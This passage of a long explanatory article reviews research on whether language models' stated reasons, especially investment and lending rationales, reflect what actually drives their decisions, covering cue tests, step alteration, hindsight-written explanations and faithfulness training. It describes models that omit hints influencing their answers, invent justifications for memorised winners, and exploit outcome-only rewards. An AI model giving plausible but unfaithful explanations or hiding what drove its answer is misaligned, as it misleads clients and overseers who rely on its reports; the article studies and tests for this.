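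However, the target is the lender's decision, not whether the borrower repaid. The public data also omit detailed credit histories, which may have been the lender's main reason for refusing. A note can therefore match the lender's decision without giving the lender's reason.

Cheng and colleagues kept the weights for tone separate from those for correctness so that a kinder note would not change the decision. They report that accuracy on notes to applicants fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%. But their precision and recall figures imply that, of the applications lenders had denied, the model approved about 31% before the tone training and about 62% afterwards. The friendlier notes may have led the model to approve more applications, which would mean that the text does influence the decision, or the new weights may have changed the decision directly.

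The models' different decisions also make the ratings harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues asked 108 online participants whether they would rather receive a note from the trained model or the untrained one. Participants chose the trained model's note in 78% of 536 comparisons. But by the same calculation, the trained model approved about 88% of the test applications and the untrained one about 59%. If the rated cases were similar, many participants were choosing between an approval and a refusal. Three loan professionals, who saw the version without tone training, also preferred the trained model's explanations, in 24 of 30 comparisons. They too were often comparing different decisions, so their preference may partly reflect the trained model's better decisions.

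### What the rewards leave out

Suppose two models each decide 85 of 100 mortgage applications correctly. One bases each decision on the explanation it has just written, while the other decides from the applicant's income and loan size and writes a suitable explanation that plays no part in the decision. Both earn a reward of 85, because the reward counts only correct decisions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about rewards for outcomes in general, and adds that training will favor whichever method takes less computation or earns the reward more reliably.

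Cheng and colleagues' argument is stronger for problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the steps, such as a long calculation, because a model that ignored those steps would lose accuracy. A forecast from a few inputs may not need written steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, reports that rewarding outcomes alone makes reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement then levels off. When training leads a model to exploit a misleading clue more often, the model does not mention the clue more often. If shares priced under ten dollars happened to do well during training, a model could learn to buy any such share while still writing about orders and debt.

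In markets, the outcome is also a very noisy reward. If a sound reason leads to a gain 52 times in 100 and an unsound one 50 times, training on gains will reinforce nearly as many bad reasons as good ones. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, warn that models rewarded only for returns memorize past winners and invent justifications for buying them. They therefore have a second language model judge whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the reasoning supports the decision, and whether the evidence supports the decision. The average of the three scores, s, runs from 0 to 1 and adjusts the reward for a return r:

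reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

A 4% gain scores 6 with a perfect rationale and 2 with a worthless one, while a 4% loss scores −4 with a perfect rationale and −8 with a worthless one.

This should discourage invented facts and reasoning that contradicts the decision. But Sun and colleagues also assume that a lucky trade will have a low s because no rationale could justify it, when many lucky trades have excellent rationales. The judge is given only the evidence, the reasoning and the decision. It would score the note "Orders rose 12% and debt fell by a third" from the model that buys anything under ten dollars close to 1, because the facts are in Tarnbrook's filings and they support buying.

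In *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model reads descriptions of 40 trading signals and of the current market, then selects up to ten signals to trade on. Its reward is the portfolio's return relative to the index, minus a penalty when a judge finds contradictions, repetition or invented content in the rationale. The paper acknowledges that the judge does not verify faithfulness.

The model's portfolio of S&P 500 stocks returned 47.9% in 2025, against 19.3% for the index. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the signals with bare formulas and retrained the model, its portfolio still returned 40.5%. The retrained model therefore achieved most of the original return without the descriptions of economic logic that make such rationales persuasive, though luck can strongly affect a single year's returns.

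Judges may even make matters worse. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, they can favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. On one narrow test of whether models admit to using a clue, models rewarded only for outcomes did better than models whose training included a judge of their reasoning.

### Explanations written in hindsight

Another problem with SEP's reflection step is that telling the model its prediction was wrong also reveals the right answer, because there are only two directions to choose from. In one example from Koa and colleagues, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had beaten earnings forecasts in the summer of 2020 but reported its first ever fall in revenue. The model predicted that the shares would fall and stressed the lost revenue. When told that this was wrong, it wrote that it had overemphasized the pandemic and neglected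 the good results, and it then predicted a rise. If the shares had fallen, SEP would have treated the original paragraph as the good explanation of the same facts.

Even if prices moved at random, reflection could turn nearly every wrong answer into a right one. The 43% increase in correct responses therefore shows that the model can argue for either direction once it knows which way the price moved, and is not evidence of forecasting skill.

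LEXMA uses hindsight in a similar way. Whenever GPT-5's decision on a training application differed from the lender's, Cheng and colleagues told it it was wrong and asked for a new response. They also told it to write the new note as if it were the initial evaluation, with no sign of a correction. GPT-5 got about 36% of the test applications wrong, so for perhaps a third of the notes that the smaller model learned from, GPT-5 had first argued for the opposite decision.

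There is still a good case for using hindsight. Analysts also learn by reviewing their mistakes, and some of the luck should average out across thousands of examples. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that hindsight can improve forecasts. Guo and colleagues trained models to look up prices and news about S&P 500 stocks and then forecast a return. The models learned from examples produced by a teacher, another language model, which in some versions was given the actual return. Guo and colleagues removed 512 of these 4,420 examples for containing information from the future and another 277 for unreasonable forecasting.

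A forecast scored 0 if its direction was wrong and up to 100 if its size was right too. On validation data, a model with 8 billion weights scored as follows.

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9 |
| Teacher did not know the return, all examples | 34.1 |
| Teacher did not know the return, correct examples only | 39.6 |
| Teacher knew the return, all examples | 38.1 |
| Teacher knew the return, faulty examples removed | 42.4 |

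Examples written in hindsight thus produced the best forecaster, provided they were filtered. But a filter that catches quotations from news published after the forecast date will probably miss a biased search for evidence. A teacher that has been told the shares rose can look up the good news and skip the bad news, and every fact it cites will be true and will predate the forecast. Keeping only the correct examples from a teacher without hindsight causes a milder form of the same problem, because it also keeps reasons that led to the right forecast by luck.

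The benefit for investors is also less certain than these scores suggest, because Guo and colleagues had selected tasks in which the evidence pointed toward the eventual return. They trained the model further with reinforcement learning and tested it on all 412 candidate tasks from March to June 2026, without this selection. It scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple momentum rule, although a larger model trained in the same way scored 35.2.

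In another experiment, they deleted the reasoning that the trained 8-billion-weight model had written while looking up material, then had the same model forecast from the material alone. Its score on the selected tasks fell only from 47.0 to 44.6. Most of its skill therefore seems to come from finding evidence and interpreting it afresh, not from the commentary that an investor would read.

In all of these designs, a model could get the full reward with reasons that had no effect on its forecast. To reward faithfulness, a developer would have to change a stated reason, or the input it refers to, run the model again and score whether the forecast changed as the reason implied. This would at least double the number of runs, and the model might learn to pass that test without becoming more faithful in general.

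## Testing whether stated reasons drive the answer

To test a finished model's reasons, a portfolio manager has to change something and run the model again. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats faithful self-description as a relation between several of a model's responses, so nobody can check it by looking at just one. Researchers developed the main tests on exam-style questions, but they also work on a trading rationale.

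### Four tests on one rationale

Suppose a language model reads Tarnbrook's filings and writes: "Margins are rising, orders rose 12% and debt fell by a third, so buy."

| Test | What to change | What to expect if the rationale is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Add an irrelevant hint to the prompt, such as a stray line reading "sample answer: buy" | If the hint makes "buy" more frequent, the reasons mention it |
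| Step alteration | In the written reasons, reverse "margins are rising" or delete it | "Buy" becomes less likely |
| Changed fact | Edit the filings so that orders fell 12% | "Buy" becomes less likely, while editing facts that the rationale leaves out makes little difference |
| Second reader | Ask someone to predict the model's answer if orders had fallen | The reader predicts better with the rationale than without it |

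The cue test needs comparison runs without the cue, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers "buy" in 50 of 100 runs without the cue and in 80 of 100 with it. The cue then accounts for roughly 30 of the 80 "buy" answers. If only five of the 80 rationales mention the cue, about 25 recommendations depended on it without telling the reader.

If the model buys anything quoted below ten dollars, the changed-fact test is the most likely to reveal it. The model would still output "buy" after the orders were edited, but not after the quoted price was changed from $9 to $90. However, the tester has to think of editing the price, which the rationale never mentions, and the edited filings have to describe a believable company.

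*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) splits the second-reader test into two rounds. The reader first predicts the answer to the changed case from the original case and answer alone, then predicts again with the explanation. The change in accuracy is the explanation's contribution. For the ten-dollar model, that contribution would be negative, because a reader who believed the rationale would wrongly expect the "buy" to change when orders fell.

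### Scoring an altered step

Step alteration gives a number if the user can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, score a step by how far changing it lowers the log-probability of the original answer:

score = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | altered reasoning)

Suppose the probability of "buy" is 0.80 after the original reasoning. If reversing the statement "margins are rising" lowers that probability to 0.78, the score is log(0.80/0.78) = 0.03, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 0.30, the score is log(0.80/0.30) = 0.98. Swaroop and colleagues found that a score under 0.5 usually means the model ignored the altered step or corrected itself, and a score above 8 usually means the text had become incoherent. They tested small models on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions,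 so these thresholds are only a rough guide for a trading model.

The score also depends on how the tester treats the sentences after the altered step. For one version of the model Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, the average score was 1.10 when the tester kept those sentences, 1.16 when the model wrote new ones, and 3.95 when the tester cut the text off at the altered step. Scores are therefore comparable only if the testers treated the later sentences in the same way.

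A high score can mislead if the altered text is unnatural, since the model may be reacting to the odd wording rather than the news about margins. A sensible control is to reword the step without changing its meaning. If "profit per sale is improving" lowers the probability of "buy" as much as "margins are falling" does, the score measures sensitivity to wording.

A low score can mislead too, because a decision can have several sufficient reasons. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) assumes that a model with faithful reasoning will change its decision when someone inserts an error. But suppose rising margins and rising orders would each justify buying Tarnbrook. Reversing either alone might leave the probability near 0.78, while reversing both might lower it to 0.25, for a score of 1.16. A tester who altered the reasons one at a time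 would wrongly dismiss both. Altering reasons in groups as well is safer, though the number of groups grows quickly with the number of reasons.

### The first studies

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that hints in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself. They gave a chat model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning. They cut this reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and asked for the answer each time.

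The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Inserting a mistake into its reasoning and letting the model continue ranked the tasks in almost the same order. In one example, the inserted mistake changed the share of television owners with at least four sets from 24% to 20%, and the model calculated a new result and picked a different option.

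A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet it influenced the answers more than in any other task except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computing time. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could already answer without it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that errors in the reasoning changed answers more often when the model split a question into parts and answered each one separately.

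*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second-reader test for free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. Across many such yes-or-no questions, readers correctly predicted the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Explanations written before the answer were not much better than those written afterwards.

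To check their test, Chen and colleagues made the models argue for answers the models had rejected. Readers' accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. The researchers also found no correlation between an explanation's plausibility and how well it predicted the model's other answers. This is direct evidence that a portfolio manager cannot identify faithful rationales by choosing the convincing ones.

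### Reasoning models and the missing cue

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, on questions with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted misleading steps into the model's reasoning and recorded whether the model openly corrected them or followed them. A test that checks only whether the answer changed would count an open correction as a failure.

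Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a cue may only be incomplete. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion weights and found, as in earlier studies, that when a cue changed an answer, the reasoning left out the cue at least 80% of the time. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the cue.

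Zaman and Srivastava also separated a cue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning the model writes. Suppose the probability of "buy" is 0.40 without the stray line. If adding the line to the prompt while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.50, the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If leaving the line out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the line present raises it from 0.40 to 0.65, the effect through the reasoning is 25 points. They found effects through the reasoning in many settings, including some with a model of 70 billion weights. A cue can therefore change the reasons a model writes, and those reasons then influence the answer.

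This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is added afterwards and has no effect on the answer. But it does not help an investor much, because the note about Tarnbrook still leaves out the stray line, and the model might not have recommended the shares without it. If an unmentioned cue changes the answer, the explanation has a serious omission, whether or not the stated reasons also had an effect.

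Sampling more answers sometimes reveals a hint that a single answer leaves out. For the smallest gemma-3 model tested, with 4 billion weights, the chance that at least one of 16 answers would mention a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. For the other two small models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting, extra samples barely raised the chance for any of the three. A fund could cheaply generate 16 rationales for the same recommendation and look for unusual reasons, but finding none would not rule out an unstated one.

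### Cue tests on newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the cue test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Five text cues changed 10,276 answers. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

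Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
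| Leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods probably differ on the professor's opinion because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the main judge counts only reasoning that relies on the opinion. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress because Young's cues were more explicit and the judging differed. Both the keyword search and the main judge still found many omissions. The reminder of an earlier answer scored poorly with the main judge, which could matter to a fund that shows a model its own previous rating.

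A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the hidden reasoning. A rough keyword count found the cue in the hidden reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found the cue in neither text in 11.8% of cases. A fund should therefore keep and check the full reasoning, if its supplier provides it, not just the final answer.

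Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested whether models can hide a hint's influence when using the hint requires a calculation. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions with hints toward a wrong option. Simple hints stated the option, while complex ones required a calculation to find it. The researchers measured how often a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that option with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

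For complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed these hints but almost always disclosed doing so. Models that need written steps to use a hint apparently have to show evidence of it in those steps. Dhoot and colleagues note that models may instead become less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

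Written reasoning can thus be informative, particularly about influences that are hard to compute, even when it is incomplete. A rationale can leave out a rule such as "buy anything below ten dollars" because applying it needs no calculation. Which calculations are hard varies by model. Most of the 11 models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. A fund that switches to a more capable model should repeat the tests, because the new model may not need to write down steps that the old one had to.

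### Planting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran step alteration on 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems in seven subjects. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a believable but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

They counted a result as faithful only if the reasoning supported the same option as the answer, both with and without the flaw, unless the text explained the change in position. The flaw also had to change the option that either the reasoning or the answer supported.

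By this measure, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful results at 73.3%, compared with 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 26.1% for Magistral-Small. Faithfulness averaged 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Most failures came from incoherence after the flaw, which includes silent corrections. In the Tarnbrook case, a silent correction would occur if the model followed a planted claim that margins are falling with several sentences in favor of selling, then answered "buy" without explanation.

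A silent correction is good evidence that the visible reasoning did not determine the answer, though it may well improve the answer, and a fund might be glad that its model ignored a false statement. One weakness of the measure is that a model also fails if it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, as a careful analyst would. Failures of this second condition were less common than incoherence, so the finding of widespread unfaithfulness probably still holds, but the figure of 49.7% is too harsh.

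The low score for mathematics differs from the 2023 result, in which algebra answers depended most on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' model could rarely solve those problems without written steps, while newer models can often recover the right answer from a flawed start. The 2023 study also measured something different, since it did not require the reasoning and the answer to agree.

Han and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and tasks, so even models that forecast well need these tests. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B, as one would expect if the rewards depend mostly on the final answer.

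Step alteration is harder with models that customers can use only through a supplier. Some suppliers don't let customers edit the reasoning, and when Han and colleagues inserted the flaw through the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had said. A fund that uses such a model can still run the other three tests.

### From reasons to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

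A trading agent can also depart from its reasons when it draws a conclusion or when it acts. It might forecast a return above the fund's threshold for buying but conclude "hold", or conclude "buy" but place no order. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) examined these steps separately in simulated poker, where software can check every decision.

The second step was very reliable. When models had to state their decision on a labeled line, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a program to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the rates for Claude and Gemini were 26.4% and 22.0%. The program misread sentences that mentioned several options, such as one that first mentions calling as an option and then favors raising. Most of this apparent unfaithfulness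 was therefore measurement error, which a fund can avoid by requiring a labeled decision.

To check the first step, Wang had the models write down their chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, a decision rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was lower than the share, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points higher, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%, restated the rule, and then called, citing its cards' "marginal strength", although the rule required it to raise.

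Haiku made such errors in 11.3% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. Nearly all of Haiku's errors (99.5%) were too cautious. Raising is the boldest option, so any error must be too cautious when the rule calls for a raise, which makes this figure less striking. A second experiment provides better evidence. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

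If a fund required the forecast, the threshold and the decision on separate lines, it could run this check on every rationale without running the model again. But the check only compares parts of the text with each other, so a model that decided first and then wrote figures to match would always pass.

### Training models to give the real reasons

Developers can also use these tests as training signals. Swaroop and colleagues replaced steps in a model's reasoning with irrelevant facts and let the model continue. They then trained it on the continuations where the replacement had made the original answer much less likely. On general-knowledge questions, the average step score rose from 0.07 to 0.72 for Mistral-7B, from 0.09 to 0.45 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.03 to 0.58 for Qwen3-4B. Scores also rose when they cut the reasoning short instead of replacing steps, so the models had not just learned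 to react to one kind of edit.

They report no significant change in accuracy, but in their own figures Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics falls from 50% to 41%, well beyond the margins of error. Another drawback is that the training rewards a model for being misled by an irrelevant statement. An investor would presumably prefer a model that notices the statement is irrelevant and points it out.

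Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the second-reader test as a training reward. They added a cue to a question and had a second language model read the first model's reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make clear whether the cue had influenced its answer. Training then made the rewritten version more likely and the misleading one less likely.

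The method worked well for cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of the answers that cues had changed before gpt-oss-120b was trained. After the training, the second model detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases, so gpt-oss-120b had not simply learned to blame a cue every time. The improvement also carried over to cues absent from training. Merely instructing a model to describe its reasoning faithfully helped much less.

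For ordinary changes to a question, which are closer to what an investor would ask about Tarnbrook, prediction improved by only about 2 points. Part of that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. On the two datasets where the reasoning improved, reading it before training raised the second model's accuracy by just 1.5 points over seeing the answer alone. After training, it added 2.4 points on one dataset and 3 on the other. These are hard cases, because Hase and Potts deliberately chose questions on which the two models disagreed, but the reasoning still added very little.

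Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, a detection score that penalizes both misses and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The explanations from a model trained this way might acknowledge the influence of a stray "sample answer: buy" but omit the influence of a stray warning against another share.

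Even when the training succeeds, it changes what the model discloses but not necessarily what it relies on. In one example, the trained model argued that an action was wrong, then said it would answer otherwise to match the user's opinion. Pres and colleagues point out that developers can change either the model's description or its behavior to make the two match. For the ten-dollar model, changing the description would produce an honest note about the share price, while changing the behavior would produce a model that actually weighs orders and debt.

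## What the tests show for financial decisions

Researchers have run few of these tests on financial decisions. Most studies so far either measure what influences a model's choices or check its reports against records. Only two, both from the same research group, compare language models' accounts of how a feature affects a prediction with the feature's measured effect. Both concern lending and similar risks, not investment.

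### What models say about a feature

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four open models with 3 to 9 billion weights to predict whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a license. They listed the features of one case in each prompt and asked only for a probability.

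A separate prompt described the task, named a single feature and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. One version asked for the label alone, and another also asked for a brief explanation.

To measure how each feature affected the model's output, the researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases in each task. For each case, the software reveals the features one at a time in four random orders, filling in the hidden ones from five typical cases. With 21 features, each order has 22 steps, including the one where every feature is hidden. A single case therefore takes about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls, and the 250 cases in each task take about 110,000.

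They then calculated the correlation between each numerical feature's values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive impact, one below -0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table shows how often these labels matched the model's own, averaged over the three tasks. The last column shows how often the model correctly ranked a pair of cases with different outcomes.

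| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, label and explanation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 55.1% |

When the models also gave explanations, their labels were right in 78 of 188 comparisons. Random guessing would get about 63 right, or a third. The models often mislabeled even the three features that most influenced their predictions. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that language models used this way cannot identify a feature's impact on their predictions.

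The tests don't support that conclusion about the rationale for a "buy" recommendation, because the models were answering a question about a feature in general, without a specific company to consider or a forecast of their own to explain. A model could correctly say that debt makes bankruptcy more likely and still give debt little weight in its own forecasts. That mismatch would show that its general statement is a poor guide to its behavior, but a rationale written for one particular forecast might be a better or worse guide.

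The question was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" meant that a higher value makes bankruptcy more likely, but a model could easily call profit "positive" because profit is good for a company. This misreading could explain two examples that the researchers plot, in which a model called its most influential bankruptcy feature positive although higher values lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names influenced the answers.

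The SHAP labels are also an imperfect standard. If a model predicts higher risk at both very low and very high values of a feature, the correlation can be close to zero and the feature is labeled neutral. With 250 cases, a correlation near 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could put it on either side of the cutoff. The SHAP values are also rough estimates from only four feature orders. When features are correlated, as accounting ratios usually are, the values depend on how the software fills in hidden features.

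Some of the models could barely do the tasks, and two of the four ranked the license cases worse than chance. A model like that may respond to features so erratically that no simple description of its behavior would be right. The result might not carry over to the much larger models a fund would use.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), the group's other audit, used the same source of loan data and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Its abstract says that the models' explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP values, but the paper reports the comparison for only two features. According to all three models' explanations, a higher debt-to-income ratio and a worse loan grade each make repayment less likely. The SHAP values agreed in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, whose predicted chance of repayment seemed to rise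 at high debt-to-income ratios.

The prompt in this audit did include a request for a brief explanation of each prediction, which is much closer to a rationale for a trade. But the paper gives no results for those explanations.

Both audits compare the language models with LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. In the loan audit, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment for LightGBM but lowered it for all three language models. This difference is not evidence that the language models' explanations are unfaithful, because two models can use a feature differently and the explanations of both can be correct. LightGBM's odd result may reflect the close link between a loan's interest rate and its grade.

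### A few client traits decide the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) studied advice to individual investors. They invented 1,000 clients whose traits varied almost independently, so a client's age, for example, revealed almost nothing about their income. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 each divided the clients' money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. In the same prompt, Ross and Lo asked each model to explain how the client's profile drove the allocation.

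Ross and Lo then trained a much simpler model to predict the language model's allocations from the client's traits. For each kind of investment, they used either a set of decision trees or a linear formula, whichever predicted better. The simpler model is informative only if it predicts well, and it explained 88% of the variation in the share of money that GPT-4o put into stocks.

Each trait's contribution to the simple model's predictions was measured as a share of the total. The concentration score is the sum of the squared shares, and it equals 1 if only one trait contributes. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the client's stated risk tolerance had a share of 88.2%, which accounts for 0.882² ≈ 0.78, nearly all of the score.

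| Model | Share of risk tolerance, stocks | Share of risk tolerance, bonds | Stocks, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

The models recommended stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Age and the number of years until the client would need the money mattered much less, except in the largest model, and income hardly mattered. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse. They argue that it conflicts with the legal duty to give suitable advice, which requires an adviser to consider how much risk a client can afford as well as how much the client wants.

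Relying on one trait can be reasonable. GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the client was saving for education, which makes sense because one of the products is a college savings plan. Ross and Lo mention an earlier study that found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Still, it would be hard to defend giving a retiree with few savings much the same portfolio as a well-paid 30-year-old because both described their risk tolerance as "aggressive".

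Requiring the models to search the web first spread the influence more evenly only in some cases. The paper reports that the concentration score for GPT-4o's stock allocations rose by 16% with web search, but this contradicts its own table, in which risk tolerance's share falls to 80.8%. With that share, the score could be at most 0.69.

The study comes close to testing faithfulness because it has both a measure of what drove the allocations and a rationale for each one, but Ross and Lo did not compare the two. They had two other language models judge the quality of the rationales for 100 clients, including how well the reasoning was tailored to each client.

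Those judgments give some reason for concern, because web search made clients' portfolios more alike even as the judges found the rationales better tailored to each client. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges found the rationale written after a web search better tailored in 87% of comparisons, but the average overlap between two clients' portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.33 to about 0.42. The full GPT-5.4 showed a milder version of the same pattern. The judges found its search-based rationales better tailored in 37% of comparisons and called most of the others a tie, while the overlap rose from 0.36 to about 0.43.

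The rationales became more personal while the portfolios became less so, which shows that a client cannot judge how personal the advice is from how personal the explanation sounds. This does not prove that any rationale was unfaithful, since two clients can have different but good reasons for holding similar portfolios.

### A picture that should not matter

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, changed something unrelated to the investment, much like the cue tests on exam questions. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds. In every round, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The software made the stock good or bad at the start of each game without telling the model. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance.

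Before each choice, the model looked at a picture and described the memories the picture brought to mind. Some pictures were cheerful, such as a successful marriage proposal, and others were grim. The model was told that the picture was unrelated to the investment. It then answered only "stock" or "bond", learned what the stock had paid in that round, and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

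This design gives a correct answer to compare with. If the stock has paid $10 in k of n rounds, the probability that it is good is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

After three gains and one loss, for example, the probability p is 1/(1 + 3⁻²) = 0.9. The stock pays 10p − 5 dollars on average, which is more than the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8.

Ten volunteers rated the mood of each picture, and Zheng sorted the ratings into ten equal groups. Each step up to a more cheerful group raised the model's chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get a total effect of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so about 15 points would be more exact. The model's estimate of the probability that the stock was good stayed close to the correct answer and moved by only 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero.

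An investor who asked one of these models why it had chosen the stock might well be told its estimated probability. That estimate would be nearly right, but the answer would not mention the picture. The estimate also often failed to justify the choice, since the models chose the stock in 46% of rounds even though they put the probability at 49% on average, far below the 80% needed. Zheng found the same mismatch without the pictures, and even with a prompt telling the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

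Poor arithmetic may explain part of that gap. A model that buys whenever the stock is more likely good than bad will buy too often, whatever pictures it sees. The effect of the pictures is harder to dismiss, because the software chose them at random.

The picture affected the models' choices but seemed not to affect their probability estimates, partly because of when Zheng asked for the estimates. The models chose soon after seeing the picture, but estimated the probability only after they had also seen the stock's latest payment. When Zheng reversed the order and asked for the estimate right after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on the estimate too.

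Much of the picture's effect seems to have come through the memories that the models wrote down. Even with the same picture, a model that described a happier memory was more likely to choose the stock. Once Zheng controlled for the memory's mood, the picture's own effect was no longer statistically significant. A reader of the whole conversation would therefore have had a clue to the influence, although the models never gave it as a reason for buying.

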